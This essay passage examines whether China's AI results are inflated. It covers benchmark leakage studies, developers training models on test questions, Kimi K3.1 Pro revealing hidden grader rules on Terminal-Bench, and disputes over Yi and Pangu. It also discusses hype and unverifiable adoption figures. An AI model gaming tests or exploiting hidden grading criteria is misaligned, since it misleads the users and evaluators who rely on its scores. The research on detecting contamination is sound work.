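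Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the start-up Moonshot AI, came fourth in an October ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the highest place for a Chinese model and three points behind the best American one (박, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, 2026). In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max became the top Chinese text model on Arena, which ranks models in blind comparisons, but four of Anthropic's models were ahead of it (DW, *中國AI競賽再升級 阿里巴巴推出最新模型*, 2026). DeepSeek and Z.ai's GLM do especially well in actual use. In the month to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter and GLM 5.3 Flash was third.

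Low prices help explain this. Artificial Analysis estimated that an earlier DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, cost about 3 cents per test task, compared with $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But China's position is not secure. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

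### Wasteful duplication or useful selection?

Gul argues that having dozens of capable developers was useful because China stays near the frontier even if one or two of them fail, and rivals cannot easily guess where the next strong model will come from. CAISI also noted "growing depth" in China's AI sector when it tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025. A planner choosing a national champion in early 2023 would hardly have picked the hedge fund side project that became DeepSeek. Baidu would have been a more natural choice, and its head, Li, was asking for fewer models. If the government had enforced Li's advice in November 2023, DeepSeek might have been among the projects it stopped. Baidu later followed its competitors in releasing models openly, after Li had argued for years that they should stay closed.

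The success of a few survivors does not prove that competition among hundreds of entrants produced it. Alibaba had its own money and engineers, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. The American frontier is largely a contest among three companies, so a country can evidently reach the frontier without so many entrants. Competition also needs some variety among models to select from, and many of the Chinese models of 2023 were near copies of ChatGPT.

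The catch-up has other possible explanations. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say that this is not the only explanation and point to efficiency. Meinhardt and colleagues link that efficiency to the shortage of advanced chips, which forced developers to get more out of the chips they had. The price war probably also made developers more efficient, which would be a benefit of overcrowding, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the chip controls.

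Open entry probably helped Chinese AI, though most of the entrants probably didn't contribute. Meinhardt and colleagues count a little over a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful open models. A field several times that size would have left room for an outsider like DeepSeek without needing 300 models. The selection argument is even weaker for the local computing centres, because a start-up closes when its investors give up, while a local government that has staked its reputation on a centre has strong reason to keep subsidizing it.

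## Are the results of China's AI drives falsified as those of 1958 were?

In 1958, commune leaders reported harvests to officials who wanted them to be large, and nobody outside the chain of command could check the granaries. Developers of Chinese AI models report to customers, investors and foreign rivals, many of whom can try the models themselves, so inventing a result outright would be risky for a leading developer. Gaming the tests is less risky, and researchers have found plenty of it. There have also been disputes over borrowed work and a great deal of hype. Local figures on AI companies and adoption are much harder to check, so false reports like those of 1958 could most easily recur there.

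### Leaderboard gaming

Developers publish their models' scores on public tests, and websites rank the models on leaderboards. A high rank brings users, investors and, in China, some official favour. Leaderboard gaming (刷榜) means tuning a model to score well on public tests without a matching gain in ability. One way is to train the model on many similar questions. Another is to train it on the test itself, so that it can recall answers it is supposed to work out. Training on the test can also happen by accident, because developers train models on huge collections of internet text, and people post test questions and solutions online.

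Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Skywork*, showed how little extra training the first method needs. They worked for Kunlun, a Chinese company, and experimented on an early version of their own model. They had already trained it on 500 billion tokens (pieces of words), and then trained it on another billion from exam-style exercises. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, rose from 6.9 to 40.7 percent. It also became worse at predicting ordinary English and Chinese text.

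They then looked for signs that other developers had done something similar. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text better, on three sets of maths problems with answers. The first set was GSM8K's training questions, which developers may use for practice, and the second was its test questions, which they should keep out of training. For the third, GPT-4 wrote new questions in the same style. A model that had seen none of the three sets should have about the same loss on each.

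| Model | Training questions | Test questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-34B (BAAI) | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| Qwen-14B (Alibaba) | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Qwen-7B (Alibaba) | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Baichuan2-13B (Baichuan) | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| ChatGLM3-6B (Zhipu) | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Skywork-13B (Kunlun) | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| InternLM-20B | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| InternLM-7B | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
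| LLaMA2-13B (Meta) | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| LLaMA-13B (Meta) | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| Baichuan-13B (Baichuan) | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Xverse-13B | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| MOSS-7B | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.49 |

The first five models in the table had much lower loss on the training questions than on the test questions. Wei and colleagues suspected that the models' developers had trained them heavily on the training questions or similar material. This inflates a model's score, but it is less serious than training on the test questions themselves.

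Only Aquila2-34B stood out on the test questions themselves. Its losses imply that it gave the correct next token an average probability of about 46 percent in the test questions and 28 percent in the new ones. Kunlun competed with the companies it was checking, and text by GPT-4 may be slightly easier to predict than text by people. But the losses of the Meta models, which show no sign of leakage, differ by only 0.03 to 0.05 between the test and new questions, compared with 0.51 for Aquila2-34B.

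Aquila's developer, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), admitted the leak. BAAI explains on the model's download page, *AquilaChat2-34B*, that a team it had often worked with recommended a collection of more than 2 million maths samples, which contained all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The team had checked the collection only for duplicates and general quality. BAAI withdrew the score and searched its 2 trillion tokens of training data for some twenty other tests. It seems to have removed the score at about the time Wei and colleagues published, perhaps slightly earlier, so it may not have been responding to them. Alibaba, Baichuan and Zhipu do not appear to have responded publicly.

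Alibaba's models continued to attract suspicion. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how often a model could supply the next ten tokens of a problem exactly. A small Qwen model did so 23 percent of the time on GSM8K test questions and 12 percent on reworded versions. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* compared 35 open models on four tests and found the most leakage in the Qwen family. Researchers later found that Qwen2.5's maths scores dropped sharply on problems it could not have seen, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

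The most striking evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), a study by researchers at Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR of four Chinese base models, which are models trained on text but not yet trained to behave as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original. In this way the researchers recovered 96 percent of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80 percent of GSM8K.

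The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. Baidu's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first among the four to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5 points, while DeepSeek's and Tencent's lost less than 2 each. The corrected score is best read as a lower bound, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having memorized them. Still, Baidu's lead over the other three came from questions its model had memorized.

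The same researchers tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished product, on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computer tasks graded by hidden rules. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi named the four vocal ranges that the hidden grader checks, although they do not appear in the task. While solving problems normally, it stated such hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Baidu and Moonshot do not seem to have replied to these findings.

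American models have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using a well-known programming test. The test consists of real bugs from public software projects. Anyone can download the fixes, and many developers train their models on them. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI had a possible motive for saying so, because calling a test contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores, especially those of open models. But the finding cast doubt on the scores of OpenAI's own model too.

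It is harder to say whether the problem is worse in China. Discover's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers wrote a new version of GSM8K. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did about as well on it as on the original, but some other models did noticeably worse. The November 2026 study of base models included no American ones, and the results for DeepSeek and Tencent show that heavy leakage is not universal in China either.

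### What independent testers find

Moonshot AI has put its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site where anyone can download it. Few people have the hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but universities, companies and foreign governments do. Baidu could be embarrassed only because it had published its base model.

Independent testers often confirm that Chinese models are strong. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's October ranking put Kimi K3.1 Pro above even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis and IBM also developed a test of how well models run company computer systems. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max scored 42 percent on it, against 47 for the best American model (Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*). Every leading model scored below 50 percent,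 so the test was not so easy that all models would score alike.

Testers also find weaknesses that a developer might prefer to leave out. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* gives two sets of scores for an earlier Kimi model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. Moonshot publicized a score of 44.9 percent with tools such as web search, ahead of GPT-5's 41.7. Artificial Analysis tested the model without tools and got 22.3 percent, behind GPT-5's 26.5. Both results can be true because the test conditions differed.

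CAISI found that the same model scored 89.3 percent on a general knowledge test, almost matching GPT-5's 89.8, but only 40 percent on a set of cybersecurity challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model's successor, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government study of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The American government has an interest in showing that Chinese models lag, but outsiders can run their own tests on the published models.

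A leaked test inflates scores even when the tester is honest. Independent testing works best with new or private questions, which testers have to keep replacing.

### Borrowed work

A developer that passes off someone else's work as its own gets credit for skills it may not have. In November 2023 the start-up 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released a model called Yi-34B, which topped a ranking of open models. Eric Hartford, a software developer, pointed out on Hugging Face that Yi used the architecture of Meta's Llama with two components renamed. 01.AI agreed to restore the original names, and said it had changed them during experiments and forgotten to change them back. It also said it had trained the model from scratch.

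An architecture is a model's design, and training fills it with billions of learned numbers. Using Llama's design was common and sensible. Wei and colleagues had said openly a month earlier that Skywork largely followed it. 01.AI's fault was giving too little credit, and Hartford's discovery did not show that Yi's abilities were fake.

The accusation against Huawei in July 2025 was more serious because it concerned a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. An anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B so closely that Huawei must have started from Alibaba's model. It compared statistical patterns in the two models' parameters and found a correlation of 0.927. Alibaba made no public accusation, and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied having built Pangu by further training another company's model. The lab said its engineers had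 designed the model themselves, trained it on Huawei's own Ascend chips and followed the licences of any open-source code they used.

Critics of HonestAGI's method found high correlations between other pairs of models that nobody suspected of copying, so the figure is weak evidence by itself. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that a team under pressure to catch up had copied Qwen models and relabelled them. If true, this would closely resemble 1958, when subordinates reported the success their superiors demanded. But nobody has confirmed the account, and Huawei has not withdrawn its denial. Huawei also had more at stake than a ranking, since Pangu was supposed to prove that Chinese chips could train a strong model.

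### Hype

Most exaggeration about Chinese AI does not require false data. A newspaper can overpromise in the way Mei Hong described without printing any false figures.

In a speech on 29 March 2025, Song-Chun Zhu called the AI field exciting on the surface but chaotic underneath. He blamed both the media and officials, arguing that neither understood AI very well. He said the media published exaggerated stories, the public believed them, and officials came under pressure to make policy to match. He also described six celebrated Chinese AI start-ups as risky, overvalued and unprofitable. Zhu has a stake in the argument, because his institute studies the nature of intelligence and he thinks large models have drawn attention away from such research.

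According to the China Media Project, Xinhua and the *People's Daily* left Zhu's criticism out of their coverage, though Caixin and other commercial outlets reported it. On 15 April an institute at Peking University issued a "clarification" on his behalf, saying that some media had misrepresented remarks made at a closed meeting. Zhu was not imprisoned, as Zhenyuan's county head was, but a scientist with less standing could well conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

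State media have little to gain from checking good news. In November 2024 Xinhua praised an image generator from the Chinese company Vidu for its consistency, quoting only the company's chief executive and one X user. When the China Media Project's researchers tried the program, they found it highly inconsistent. Companies also have their own ways of creating hype, and Franzen reports allegations about paid influencers at the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

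In mid-2024 a trade newspaper under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department warned media organizations against "excessive hype", saying that some had started big AI projects without understanding what the technology could do. *The Structural Flaws Haunting China's AI Rollout* (2026), a Caixin Global commentary published in March, urged readers to look past the "dazzle of benchmark scores". It criticized blind faith in ever more data, a fixation on supply, and neglect of who gets the wealth. These criticisms concern bad judgement, and a country could make all of these mistakes while reporting its results truthfully.

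### Company counts and adoption figures

The China Media Project found that an online platform under Jiangxi's propaganda department announced an AI studio with a long list of planned content, almost none of which appeared. State television promised 26 episodes of an AI-generated series and stopped after six. Shanghai's broadcaster made five videos in five months, while big outlets were boasting that AI had cut production from weeks to days. These are the closest documented cases to the "satellites" of 1958, but they are more broken promises than invented output, and anyone could check how much had been released.

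Counting the factories and government offices that really use AI is harder, but the AI Plus programme sets national targets of more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. An office might count as an adopter because it has a chatbot that its staff never open. Both the local official who reports the figure and the superior who receives it gain from meeting the target. Artificial Analysis and CAISI can't check these figures because they test models and have no access to the offices.

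Company counts have a similar weakness. A firm that calls itself an AI company may qualify for subsidies, and a city with many such firms looks successful. The figure of more than 4,311 leading AI enterprises, which the Daily Economy essay questions, could therefore be an accurate count of companies that have little to do with AI. Checking it would require the definition used and a list of the companies counted.

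False reporting for money or promotion continued after Mao's death. In 2016 China's finance ministry found that five makers of electric vehicles had fraudulently claimed about 1 billion yuan in subsidies, partly for vehicles they had not finished building. A few months later the governor of Liaoning, a province that now has an ambitious AI target, admitted that local governments there had falsified their fiscal figures from 2011 to 2014. Neither case involved AI, but local AI programmes create the same incentives today. The government eventually exposed the fraud itself in both cases.

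Productivity statistics are an indirect check on reports of AI adoption. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University quoted by Fu, observes that heavy investment in AI has not yet raised productivity across the economy. That would be expected if many of the reports were hollow, but also if they were honest, since American businesses bought computers for years before economists could find the benefit in the figures.
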